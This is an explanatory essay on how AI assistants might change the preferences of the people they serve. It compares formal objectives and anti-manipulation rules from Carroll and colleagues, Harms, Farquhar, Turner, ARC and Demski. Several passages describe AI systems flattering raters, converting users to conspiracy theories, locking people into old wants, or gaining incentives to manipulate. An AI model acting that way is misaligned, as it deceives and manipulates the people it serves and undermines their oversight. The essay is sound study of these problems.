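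Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody then has to choose an objective that scores whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such objective can be written as a single reward function that takes changing preferences into account, by including the entire history in the state and giving the score as reward at the end. But because this works for every objective, good or bad, it doesn't help anyone choose one.

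In a test case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy, but does nothing about it. His assistant can motivate him to start, but once he is a poet he hates it. An agent with the frozen objective makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates each further step at −10. So an agent with this objective can also change the preferences people started with, if satisfying those preferences causes the change.

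The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, with faults from their examples.

| Objective | Preferences that do the scoring | What an agent with this objective does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward (updating) | Those the person holds at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and pushes Derek into poetry |
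| Initial reward (frozen) | Those the person held at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry and shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, provided the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | Does nothing in most of the examples |
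| Myopic reward | Those of the present moment, looking one step ahead | Pushes Derek into poetry and shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Behaves well or badly depending on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold, each with a veto | Does nothing in several of the examples |

Six of the eight objectives can lead to influence that the researchers consider undesirable. The other two, the constrained objective and ParetoUD, avoid it mostly by doing very little. The examples are tiny, and the researchers say readers may disagree with their verdicts, but one plausible counterexample is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in general.

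The final reward resembles a common way of training language models. Human raters compare finished responses, so a response can influence the rater before being judged. Flattering the rater, sounding authoritative and leaving out awkward facts can all raise the rating. Under the final reward, even an agent that looks only one step ahead has a reason to convert Bob, because Bob gives his verdict only after he has been converted.

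The obvious answer to lock-in is to allow for natural shifts by judging the assistant against the preferences a person would have developed without it. If Tomas would have taken up composing on his own, his later desire to compose counts, and the assistant has no reason to stand in his way. But if he would have become discouraged and dropped music by the spring, the assistant would cater to his lack of interest, even though a little encouragement might have given him years of pleasure. An assistant with this objective has no incentive to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

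ParetoUD allows some improvement. A policy passes if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to hold. The AI then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would rank staying undecided last whether as a cook, as a teacher or while still undecided, so the AI may encourage either career.

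Every set of preferences that the AI could bring about has a veto, so a more powerful AI faces more vetoes, and one that could produce nearly any preferences could do almost nothing. An assistant that can only book lessons might need the agreement of Tomas the cellist and Tomas the composer. One that could make him detest music would also need the agreement of the Tomas who detests it, and he would turn down the lessons.

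A ninth objective of this kind probably wouldn't do much better. Bob's numbers could also describe a child who comes to love practising scales, and an objective that depends only on those numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The numbers don't include the reason one change is acceptable and the other isn't. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that any single objective gives the right result in every such case.

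Later work has largely accepted this conclusion. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and argues that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's evolving preferences should count. It treats influence as unavoidable and not inherently bad, and aims to govern it responsibly without guaranteeing neutrality. That seems sensible, but it gives up on the easy repair, because governing influence requires a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

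### What people would want under better conditions

The privileged reward would be fine if the designer picked the right preferences. The best-known candidates are idealised preferences, meaning what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. Philosophers had already described a similar figure, the ideal observer. Richard Brandt described him as fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, while Roderick Firth required him to be omniscient.

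This seems to solve both of Tomas's problems. If he knew what years of humming, playing and composing would be like, he would presumably reject humming and might well choose composing. The assistant also can't affect what he would want under those conditions by changing him now, as long as the designer bases the idealisation on Tomas as he was at the start. Changing the real Tomas would then gain the assistant nothing in itself, and the assistant wouldn't have to hold him to his first idea of what he wanted.

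The designer now has to specify the idealisation, starting with which version of the person to idealise. "What Tomas wants" could mean his urge this minute, which on a Tuesday evening might be to lie down. It could mean the goals he would name if asked on the spot, such as playing the cello, or those he would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, such as seeing more of his sister. It could also mean some combination of everything he has learned to value, including things he isn't aware of, or what he would want after years of reflection. Nobody yet knows what those last two would be. An agent that took the momentary urge as the whole of Tomas might freeze him in a single blissful moment and count that as success.

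The designer also has to decide what "knowing more" includes. It can't include knowing everything, because vivid knowledge of what a drug feels like might make someone want it. Tomas may reach a different conclusion if he hears the case for playing before the case for composing than if he hears them in the other order, so the designer has to specify an order or a way to combine the results. The designer also has to specify when reflection stops. After ten years of it, Tomas may have become wiser, or he may have become someone who no longer cares about music and whom the present Tomas wouldn't trust to choose for him.

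The specification of the reflection also has to exclude manipulation, because whoever chooses the arguments Tomas hears, their order and the company he keeps while he thinks can steer him as effectively as an assistant can in real life. The designer hoped that using idealised preferences would avoid the need for a non-manipulation clause, but defining those preferences requires one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer's language already contains 8 starting persons, 32 bodies of information, 1,024 ways of reflecting and 16 stopping points. Picking one of each takes 3 + 5 + 10 + 4 = 22 bits, which divides the weight under a simplicity prior by about four million. If the designer instead has to describe a way of reflecting from scratch, that alone could take far more than 22 bits.

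The pointer may still be much shorter than a list of human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces an exchange in which Yudkowsky agrees that a rule which correctly learned and idealised all human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. He adds that any such rule stated in English will be either too vague to mean anything or lethal in a way he could point out. These claims are compatible because the shortest good pointer could be quite short compared with a list of human values and still be longer than any pointer people have managed to write down.

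It is also hard to find out what idealised Tomas wants, because nobody can observe him. An agent would have to infer it from the conduct of the actual Tomas, who makes mistakes, so it would need to know which of his actions are mistakes. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be playing badly or losing on purpose. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier results that behaviour alone can't in general distinguish these cases, and they doubt that anyone will get access to a person's "true reward function", if there is such a thing.

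Even an agent that has the right answer could be an unpleasant assistant. If idealised Tomas wants to compose and actual Tomas hates it, an agent that serves idealised Tomas will push actual Tomas into composing, much as the frozen objective makes Derek a poet. To Tomas, this agent would seem very similar to one that follows a benefactor's standard.

### Does it help if the agent is unsure?

Russell's group at CHAI hopes that an agent will treat people carefully if it knows that it doesn't know what they want. In an assistance game, the agent tries to maximise a person's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, which it can't see and must infer from her behaviour. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot that normally takes the children to the park on Saturdays. This Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading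 the door. A robot with a fixed instruction tries to go anyway, while a robot in an assistance game infers that she doesn't want the trip. Russell describes such an agent as starting with weak beliefs about the utility function, which gradually converge as it asks permission and observes.

This protects well against ignorance. But in the form Russell describes, only the agent's beliefs change, while the person's utility function stays the same. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking it nine times as likely that Tomas wants to play the cello as that he wants to hum. He then spends five cheerful evenings humming, and each is three times as likely if he wants to hum. The odds move from 9 to 1 for the cello to 27 to 1 for humming (3^5 / 9 = 27), and the assistant concludes that he probably wanted to hum from the beginning. If the assistant's own recordings made him want to hum, this conclusion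 is false, but the assistant's hypotheses don't include the true one, that he wanted to play the cello and now wants to hum.

Uncertainty about what a person wants weakens one motive for manipulation. A consistent Bayesian agent, which revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, can't expect new evidence to shift those beliefs in a direction it has chosen in advance. If it thinks Tomas's wants are fixed, it has no reason to plan to change them. But training or chance can still lead it to influence him without a plan, and it would then mistake the result for evidence of what he wanted all along.

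A designer could instead have the agent treat changes in Tomas's behaviour as errors. That protects him from the humming, but the agent will also treat his composing as a lapse and keep bringing him back to the cello. As long as the model has only one set of preferences, it has to treat a change of mind either as a discovery, which means accepting manipulation, or as a mistake, which locks Tomas into his old preferences.

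If the model does let preferences change, the agent can be unsure how they will develop, which makes caution useful again. But someone must then decide which of the changing preferences the agent should serve. Carroll and colleagues assume for their analysis that the AI already knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change which one the person has. They still find no neat solution, so the difficulty can't be due to uncertainty.

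### Desires that somebody supplies

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a similar case in which everyone knows all the facts and the only question is which desires count. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure, the desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you will have a lifetime supply. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, the offer gives you about 14,600 strong ones over forty years. Few people would accept it or think it made their lives better.

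The case counts against adding up satisfied desires, whatever their origin. Parfit responded by distinguishing local desires from global ones, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. If only global desires count, you can prefer the life without the drug even though it contains fewer satisfied desires. An agent could likewise ask Tomas which whole life he prefers. He would probably reject the humming if asked at the start, but after the change he might look back over everything and sincerely prefer the humming. Global desires can change too, so the designer still has to choose when to ask.

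Carroll and colleagues construct a numerical example similar to Parfit's case. A person in her natural state gives 5 points to the AI leaving her alone and 0 to its influencing her. In the influenced state, she gives 25 points to its leaving her alone and 20 to further influence. Both versions of her would rather the AI left her alone. Yet over ten moments, the updating objective gives 50 points if the AI always leaves her alone and as much as 185 if it influences her nine times and then stops. The second total is higher only because she gives more points to both options once she is influenced. Adding the points from the two states assumes that a point means the same in both, which neither version of her has agreed to.

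In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her new desire is harmless and satisfied, but it is hard to see what good we have done her. Fehige concludes that creating a desire and satisfying it is no better than not creating it, and that what matters about desires is that they not be frustrated. On this view a satisfied desire counts as zero and a frustrated one as less than zero, so the addict's 14,600 doses add nothing.

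An agent that scored outcomes this way would have no reason to give people new desires just to satisfy them. But Tomas's assistant replaces one desire with another. His wish to play the cello, which lessons fulfil to degree 0.6, leaves a frustration of 0.4, while his wish to hum leaves only 0.02. If only his current desires count, the assistant still prefers the humming, and it would do even better by leaving him with no desires.

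To prevent this, the designer would have to keep counting a desire after somebody has removed it. Tomas's old wish should presumably still count if the assistant wore it down, but not if he gave it up after thinking it over. So the designer again has to distinguish manipulation from counsel to decide when an old desire stops counting.

### What the repairs cost

A designer who already has a pointer to what people want can specify the frozen objective just by adding a date, and picking one day out of a century takes only about sixteen bits. But the frozen objective gives the agent a reason to keep Tomas from composing, and that reason gets stronger as the agent's horizon gets longer.

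Natural shifts require a description of how things would have gone without the agent, and ParetoUD requires that plus the range of preferences the agent could produce. Both descriptions may be fairly short for a learner that already understands cause and effect, because most of the details are facts it can learn. With natural shifts, Tomas gets an assistant that can't help him want anything better than he would have wanted anyway, and with ParetoUD he may get one that hardly does anything.

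Idealised preferences could give the best outcome but need the longest specification. In the inequality P + C < B, using them lengthens the pointer P and is supposed to shorten the clause C. The total falls only if the description of good reflection is shorter than the clause it replaces, and that description must also exclude manipulation. Counting Tomas's wish to remain free to change his mind requires a shorter specification, because the pointer already covers his wishes. How well it works depends on whether Tomas, or anyone else, can say what makes a change of mind his own.

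## Can a rule against manipulation be defined exactly?

Counting Tomas's wish to remain free to change his mind helps only if somebody can say which influences he would accept. Several researchers have tried to write a rule for this that is exact enough to apply to cases they hadn't thought of. Three test cases make their attempts easier to compare. In the first, Nora is about to go out to buy paper when her assistant tells her that the shop is closed, so she stays at home. In the second, the assistant tells her true and moving stories about how pigs suffer on farms, until she cares far more about pigs. In the third, it shows her an advertisement for paperclips that is so persuasive that everyone who watches it wants the whole world turned into paperclips, and keeps wanting this.

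Almost everyone would want the rule to allow the news about the shop and forbid the advertisement. People would disagree about the pig stories. The stories are true and Nora may be glad she heard them, but she didn't ask for them, and the assistant chose them for their effect. Anyone who writes a definition that allows or forbids the stories is taking a side in that disagreement.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews most of the attempts to define manipulation. He finds none that would serve his purpose, which is to give safe motives to an AI that would learn somewhat as a human brain does. On his account, people ordinarily decide whether someone was manipulated by tracing an action back to the will that started it. If Bob lies to Nora about what a button does and she presses it, they trace the action through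 her to Bob. They stop there because they treat a will as having no causes of its own. But wants do have causes, such as hunger, upbringing or a friend's remark. An AI that understood Nora well enough to trace these causes would never find an action that started with her, so the everyday method would give it no way to tell manipulation from other influences.

A definition based on false beliefs does not depend on such a picture of the will. According to a commenter on Byrnes's review, one party deceives another by communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably lead the other to act on a mistaken belief, in a way that serves the deceiver. This definition covers the button example but not the news about the shop. It may miss the pig stories, which are true and may be complete, and the advertisement, which may contain no claims. The other candidate definitions are therefore based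 on changes to a person's wants as well as her beliefs.

### Comparing with an AI that did nothing

The fully deferring AI that Max Harms favours needs a rule against manipulation more than most AIs do. Harms expects that adding such a rule to the goal of helping someone get what they want would turn that goal into either corrigibility or "something significantly more complicated".

In 2024 he proposed a measure that compares what a person would value if the AI followed a policy π with what she would value if it did nothing:

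manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π_0)) − 1.

Here V is what the person values, π_0 is the policy of doing nothing, and P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values she might have if the AI follows π. The function sim equals 1 when two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. Harms's example is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Empowerment is the amount by which π raises the person's power to shape the world through her actions, so the numerator exceeds 1 only if the AI has made her less powerful. An AI that changes neither her values nor her power scores 0.

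Suppose Nora has a 20 per cent chance of coming to care deeply about pigs if the assistant does nothing, and a 50 per cent chance if it tells her the stories. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223, so sim is 0.8. If her power stays the same, the stories score 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. If the advertisement raises her chance of wanting a world of paperclips from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, it scores about 89.

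The measure penalizes manipulation but doesn't rule it out. Harms scores a policy by multiplying empowerment by sim, because he sees no obvious rate at which to trade one off against the other. The pig stories reduce that score by a fifth, so the assistant would still tell them if they increased Nora's empowerment by more than a quarter.

Harms penalises both counsel and manipulation as a stopgap, and doesn't claim to separate them. He points out that the penalty would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes at first thought this understated the damage, since a plain fact can also change what a person wants. For example, Nora might want to go to the shop until she hears that it is closed.

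In reply, Harms restricted the rule to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. He described driving home and learning that an accident had closed the road. He took a detour, which changed his plan but not how he judged outcomes. By the same reasoning, the assistant may tell Nora about the shop, but it shouldn't tell her intense stories that change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes then added a note to his review saying that he had perhaps overstated the objection. He still can't use the rule, because he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction.

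With this restriction, the rule allows the news about the shop and penalises both the pig stories and the advertisement. Other cases are harder to classify. Nora gave up writing when she heard how few first novels find a publisher. The news changed her plan if she had wanted to write only in order to be published, but it changed a terminal value if she had loved writing for its own sake and the news made her stop loving it. Nora may not know which happened, but the rule can't be applied to her case until somebody decides.

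Comparing with doing nothing also gives odd results when someone else is trying to influence Nora. Suppose a cult has a 50 per cent chance of winning her over if the assistant does nothing, and the assistant can reduce this to 20 per cent by giving her somewhere quiet to think. That changes the distribution of her values, so it scores 0.21 for manipulation, nearly as much as the pig stories, even if she asked for the help. Harms accepts this objection and calls the version he published obviously inadequate. He adds that, in the extreme case, an AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them.

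It is also unclear what would happen if an AI did nothing for years. Its owners would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed people's values, an AI that follows Harms's rule has a reason to make the same changes itself, so that people end up with the values they would have had if it had done nothing.

Harms proposes making the comparison over a shorter period. We might imagine that the assistant has a tiny chance of freezing each minute, and compare Nora's values now with what they would be if it had just frozen. Her values would be much the same either way, so the assistant could protect her from the cult if she asked.

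A short comparison, however, gives slow changes a low score. Suppose the assistant spreads the pig stories over 300 steps, each raising the chance that Nora comes to care deeply by a tenth of a percentage point. If the comparison restarts at every step, each step scores very low, because for small changes D grows roughly with the square of the change. The 300 scores add up to about 0.0007, compared with 0.25 for the same change made all at once. An assistant that made Nora's evenings on the sofa a little more pleasant each week would therefore get a very low score.

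The measure of empowerment has a worse fault. Harms defines a person's power as how much better things go, by her own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on values picked at random. In his example, Queen Alice gives pizza 80 points, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and she orders her favourite nine times in ten. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power over her diet is about 57 points. If they ignore her orders and read her wishes from her body language, she always gets pizza, but her power is zero.

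Because this measure is a difference, an AI can also raise it by making the alternative worse. Suppose people's actions always reveal their values, and the outcome depends only on those actions. When the AI sees an action that expresses the values v′, it then does best to bring about the outcome d with the highest

v′(d) − E_v[v(d)],

where E_v is the average over all the values a person might have had. It would give someone who asked for paperclips her paperclips, and would also spoil whatever people with other values might have cared about, if she didn't mind. The penalty for changing values doesn't prevent this, because nobody's values need to change. Harms has since warned that the formalism is critically flawed and gives the AI an incentive to ruin the universe. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, treat the design of a formal metric for corrigibility as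 part of a research programme.

Byrnes also considers using what the person would conclude, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, as the baseline. The AI gives counsel if it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. The pig stories would then be counsel if Nora would come to care about pigs on reflection. This looks more promising than a baseline of the AI doing nothing, but it requires making all the choices that idealised preferences leave open.

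### Removing the reason to manipulate

Harms's rule limits how far a person's values may move. A designer could instead let them move freely and remove the AI's reason to care which way they go. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt developed a version of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer marks some part of the world as delicate, such as what Tomas wants, and the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by way of that part. For an assistant that serves Tomas's wants, we can write this as

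U_path(π) = E[ Σ_t F(w_t(π, P°), P°_t) ].

P° is the course that Tomas's wants would have taken without the assistant. The term w_t(π, P°) is the state of the world at time t if the assistant followed π while his wants took that course. In effect, the assistant plans for an imaginary Tomas whose wants it can't influence.

Praising Tomas's humming now gains the assistant nothing, because the imaginary Tomas still wants to play the cello. Keeping him away from the composition class doesn't help either, because the calculation assumes that he takes up composing anyway and credits the assistant for helping him compose. The natural shifts objective scores outcomes by the same wants, but Tomas's real wants still affect those outcomes, so the assistant can still gain by controlling what he wants. Neither objective gives the assistant a reason to help him towards better wants.

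A rule that removes an assistant's reason to change people's wants doesn't forbid it from changing them. Suppose the paperclip advertisement is also very funny, and Nora likes to laugh. The assistant shows it to her to make her laugh, and gives the change in her wants no weight for or against showing it.

The designer must also decide which parts of Nora are delicate. If only her wants are delicate, the assistant can still gain by changing her beliefs, so it tells her that the shop is closed. It could also tell her something useful but false. If her beliefs are delicate too, it has no reason to lie to her, but it also gains nothing by telling her about the shop. In either case, it might tell her the pig stories because she enjoys sad stories, but never to make her care about pigs.

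Byrnes discusses a broader form of indifference, in which the AI provides relevant information without aiming for people to want anything in particular. He thinks this fits the everyday notion of manipulation well and has a lot in its favour. But he believes the most important use of a very capable AI is discovering important truths, especially about making AI safe, and explaining them to people. A good explainer notices where a listener is confused and tries another approach, which requires caring whether she understands. Since beliefs and wants are entangled, an AI that influences what Nora believes about farms also influences what she will want to eat. Byrnes expects that an AI indifferent to the result would be incomprehensible or unhelpful.

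A commenter on the review proposes a narrower target, in which the AI would make sure that people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without trying to influence their conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to change their minds. Another commenter would let the AI influence beliefs on topics people have asked about, provided it mostly ignores what they might do as a result. If the AI worried about their decision, it could write an open note explaining why, but it shouldn't frame the discussion to get a different decision.

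These proposals answer part of Byrnes's objection, since a teacher can care whether a pupil understands an argument without caring whether she accepts it. It is hard, though, to decide what full understanding includes. An assistant could explain to Nora what researchers know about pain in pigs and stop there, even if she shrugged. But if she has no idea what a pig's life on a farm is like, she arguably hasn't understood the evidence, and a moving story may be the best way to show her.

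Letting an AI try to improve people's understanding is also risky when the AI is wrong. Another commenter on Byrnes's review points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand what he believes is true, and can't tell by introspection that he differs from a good teacher. Such an AI is therefore only as safe as its beliefs are accurate, unless the designer also limits how hard it may try to change what people believe.

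### Keeping the effects small

An AI might avoid manipulation by avoiding large effects of any kind. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a well-known method for this, attainable utility preservation. In a simple form, it subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, for i = 1, …, n.

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Each Q_i measures how well the agent could do from then on if it pursued some other goal i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The other goals needn't matter to anyone, because an action that greatly changes the agent's prospects for many arbitrary goals is probably drastic.

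The penalty would probably stop an assistant from showing the advertisement to the public, because a world full of people who wanted only paperclips would change how well the assistant could achieve almost any goal. It would normally allow the news about the shop. Whether it allowed the pig stories would depend on who heard them. Nora's change of heart has little effect on anything else if she lives alone and buys ham once a week, but it could have a large effect if she runs a chain of supermarkets.

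The size of an effect is a poor guide to whether an influence is manipulative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tomas's assistant gains 0.38 a month under the updating objective by getting him to hum instead of playing the cello. This hardly changes the assistant's prospects. If the average change is 0.02 and λ is 1, the penalty is much less than the gain, so the assistant still manipulates him. Now suppose that another assistant could earn a reward of 0.5 by truthfully telling a hospital that one of its medicines is contaminated. The warning changes what thousands of people do, and if this shifts the assistant's prospects by 0.6 on average, the penalty exceeds the reward and the assistant keeps quiet. Raising λ far enough to protect Tomas would prevent even more warnings. Byrnes argues more generally that counsel and manipulation both affect people's goals, so a limit on impact can't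 distinguish them.

A designer could base the penalty on what Nora could attain instead of what the assistant could. This would protect her money, her health and her free evenings. But Nora on the sofa still has a desk, a laptop and three free hours every night. She could write the novel if she chose to, so the penalty would not apply. Byrnes objects that attainable utility preservation and related ideas treat people as free to choose what they do, and leave out the causes of their choices. The assistant influenced Nora by changing those causes.

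### Asking the people she might have become

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, approached the problem from another direction in its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal honestly what it knows. An appendix to the report discusses how to avoid subtle manipulation. A commenter on Byrnes's review, who has low confidence in this reading, summarises the rule as follows:

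take action A if and only if the future selves {S_a : a in the action space} like A on aggregate.

S_a is the person Nora would become in the long run if the assistant took action a. A simpler rule for judging an action A would ask only S_A. If A is showing Nora the advertisement, S_A loves paperclips and approves. ARC's rule, on this reading, also asks the Noras who would result from all the other actions. They can ask an AI that honestly answers questions with clear answers what the world would look like if Nora had seen the advertisement. They learn that it would be full of paperclips, and nearly all of them reject it.

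The verdict depends on how much weight each action gets. If the assistant has 99 harmless actions and one that shows the advertisement, the future Noras who haven't seen it outnumber the one who has. But the assistant could also show it in 900 versions that differ only in border colour. If each version counted as a separate action, most future Noras would love paperclips. The designer therefore needs a prior, a way of weighting actions before asking anyone. On the commenter's reading, Nora may also ignore future selves who hold crazy beliefs or who went through something clearly not fine. This would exclude the 900 who love paperclips, but only because she could already recognise a clear case of manipulation.

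Subtler influence is harder to exclude. In the commenter's example, an AI can give someone a series of experiences that change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The experience at step t moves her view by 1/2^t, either toward cats or toward dogs. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, an AI free to choose every direction could bring her to any view within 1 of where she started. The first experience matters most, because all the later ones together can at most cancel it.

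Under ARC's rule, the AI has to consider the selves who would result from every possible series. If the prior treats both directions as equally likely at every step, these selves are spread evenly between −1 and +1, where 0 is her current view. Their average is 0, with half on each side, so most reasonable ways of combining their views would leave her current view unchanged.

Now suppose that experiences in favour of cats are easier to arrange, and the prior gives them a probability of 3/4 at every step. The average view is then

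Σ_t (3/4 − 1/4) / 2^t = 0.5.

The median, the view with half the weight on either side, is about 0.70. So changing the prior moves the result from 0 to 0.5, and using the median instead of the average moves it again, even though Nora and the experiences are the same.

The commenter also considers a single large experience that moves the person 1 towards cats, with nothing comparable for dogs. If the prior gives equal weight to having the experience and never having it, the average is 0.5. A simplicity prior would give the experience less weight if it is complicated to produce. If producing it takes three more bits to describe than leaving it out, the odds are 8 to 1 against it, the average falls to 0.11 and the median is 0. If shielding her from it takes the three extra bits, the average rises to 0.89 and the median is 1. With the median, a difference of a few bits in describing the AI's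 actions can therefore determine whether she changes her mind completely or not at all.

The pig stories resemble this single large experience, since there may be no equally moving stories on the other side. Whether ARC's rule allows them depends on which prior and which method of combining views someone chooses. The rule should allow the news about the shop under almost any choice of the two, because hardly any future self would want Nora to have made the wasted walk.

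The commenter expects the rule to give bad results for extremely capable AI if it relies only on future humans, but to work in practice if people can pass the judgement to an aligned AI before AI becomes that capable. At each step, Nora may choose who counts as her future self, including someone or something she trusts more than herself. This could make the later judgements much better, but only if she can tell which AI deserves her trust while other systems may be trying to influence her choice.

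### Changes a person would trust in advance

ARC's rule asks people who don't exist yet. The researcher Abram Demski prefers to ask which changes of mind a person would trust beforehand. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says how a person's present beliefs should relate to her future ones:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r.

If Nora learned that tomorrow she will think rain 70 per cent likely, by this principle she should think it 70 per cent likely today. The principle makes sense whenever she expects to be better informed later. Demski compares it to a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice can't predict the grandmaster's next move, but he would copy that move if he were playing to win from the same position.

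The reflection principle has well-known exceptions. In a month, Nora will remember less about today's lunch than she does now, so she shouldn't defer to her future opinion about it. She also shouldn't defer to the opinions she will hold when drunk, or after somebody has systematically misled her about her own memory. In a comment on Byrnes's review, Demski calls a process that changes opinions legitimate if it respects the reflection principle and illegitimate otherwise. He extends this to preferences. Many people would predictably enjoy heroin and want more of it, and they avoid it because they don't accept that change in their preferences as legitimate. He thinks an AI should avoid influences that people would reject in the same way.

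Nora would presumably accept the opinion about the shop that she will have after the assistant tells her it is closed, so this change is legitimate. She would reject the wants she would have after the advertisement. The pigs are a more interesting case. Averaging the reflection principle over everything she might come to think gives

P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)],

so a person who follows it can't expect her opinion to move in a particular direction. Suppose Nora gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a pig's suffering matters as much as a dog's, and she is certain that the stories would raise this to 0.8. If she trusts the stories as a guide, she should move to 0.8 before hearing them. If she would rather stay at 0.3, she doesn't trust them, and the change would be illegitimate. The definition leaves the verdict to her.

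Her trust can be misplaced, though. A commenter on the review suggests that influence becomes guidance if a person consents to it, as in therapy or coaching. Another replies that people who consent to coaching or therapy sometimes end up feeling manipulated, because they agreed based on a prediction about the coach. Someone who trusts a guru completely could consent to almost any change he made in her, while someone who trusts nobody might reject even sound advice as illegitimate.

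Demski uses "legitimacy" as convenient terminology and says that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question. He expects the answer to be complex in the same way that human value is. If so, his definition helps a designer see what the non-manipulation clause has to contain, but the clause would still be long.

He has also worked on a formal notion of agency, but Byrnes explains why that alone wouldn't be enough. Under this definition, we recognise an agent when we can predict the result it will bring about better than the steps it will take. If an AI brainwashed Nora into wanting paperclips and she then carried out a brilliant plan to make them, she would still count as an agent. The definition doesn't cover where her goal came from, so we couldn't use it to tell that somebody else gave it to her.

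### What the definitions leave open

Each row of the table lists the choices a designer would still have to make before they could use the definition to judge new cases. Splitting or merging some entries would change the totals slightly.

| Definition | Choices it leaves open | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an AI that did nothing | What doing nothing means, and for how long; which values are terminal; how to measure similarity; how to trade changed values against help | 4 |
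| Indifference to what people end up wanting | Which parts of a person are delicate; how those parts would have developed without the AI; how far it may aim at a listener's understanding | 3 |
| Attainable utility preservation | Which other goals to use; how far ahead to look; what doing nothing means; the weight λ | 4 |
| ARC's rule, on the commenter's reading | Who counts as a future self; how much weight each action gets; how to combine the selves' views; which questions have clear answers | 4 |
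| Legitimacy | Which ways of changing a person's mind count as legitimate; at what time, and by whose trust, to judge them | 2 |

These numbers don't give the length C of the non-manipulation clause in bits. A designer could specify λ to three significant figures with about ten bits, while a rule for sorting terminal values from plans might take thousands. Legitimacy leaves the fewest choices open, but Demski expects that one of them may be as complex as human value.

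## Does the rule depend on a standard of what is good for people?

If every adequate rule against manipulation is as complex as Demski expects legitimacy to be, adding such a rule brings back everything the pointer was supposed to leave out. The argument that this must happen has four steps.

1. Whatever an agent does for people or says to them changes what they want at least a little, so a rule against all influence would stop it from doing anything.
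2. The rule therefore has to separate good changes from bad ones.
3. Only a standard of what is good for people can separate them.
4. An agent that defers to people without manipulating them therefore contains such a standard, and it needs the pointer as well.

If this is right, P + C can't be less than B, so a designer who wants a short specification should leave out the pointer and build the benefactor.

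All help seems to influence people somewhat, but a rule could forbid influence that an agent exerts on purpose and allow the rest, without judging any of the resulting changes. A surgeon has to tell a patient either that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and patients may be more likely to agree if they hear about survival. Some writers conclude that a surgeon who picks the wording for its effect isn't manipulating anyone, because some wording was unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview and can't help bumping into people in a crowded subway car. This doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

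The step from there to "good changes" and "bad ones" is also too quick. Nora gave up writing after her assistant told her the truth about first novels. That may have been the worst decision of her life, but it came from counsel. A trick that kept her writing might have made her happy, but it would still have been a trick. The rule has to separate acceptable ways of changing people from unacceptable ones, so the argument works only if recognising an acceptable way requires knowing what is good for the person.

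### Words of approval

One reason to think we can't is how people talk. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes describes "counsel" and "manipulation" as an emotive conjugation, a set of words for the same thing that differ in how much the speaker approves of it. For example, people call themselves thrifty and their neighbours stingy. We are more likely to call an interaction counsel when it seems good to us and manipulation when it seems bad. Byrnes adds that people who become good at predicting what will change others' wants mostly take full advantage of that skill, and think of this as inspiration or charismatic leadership.

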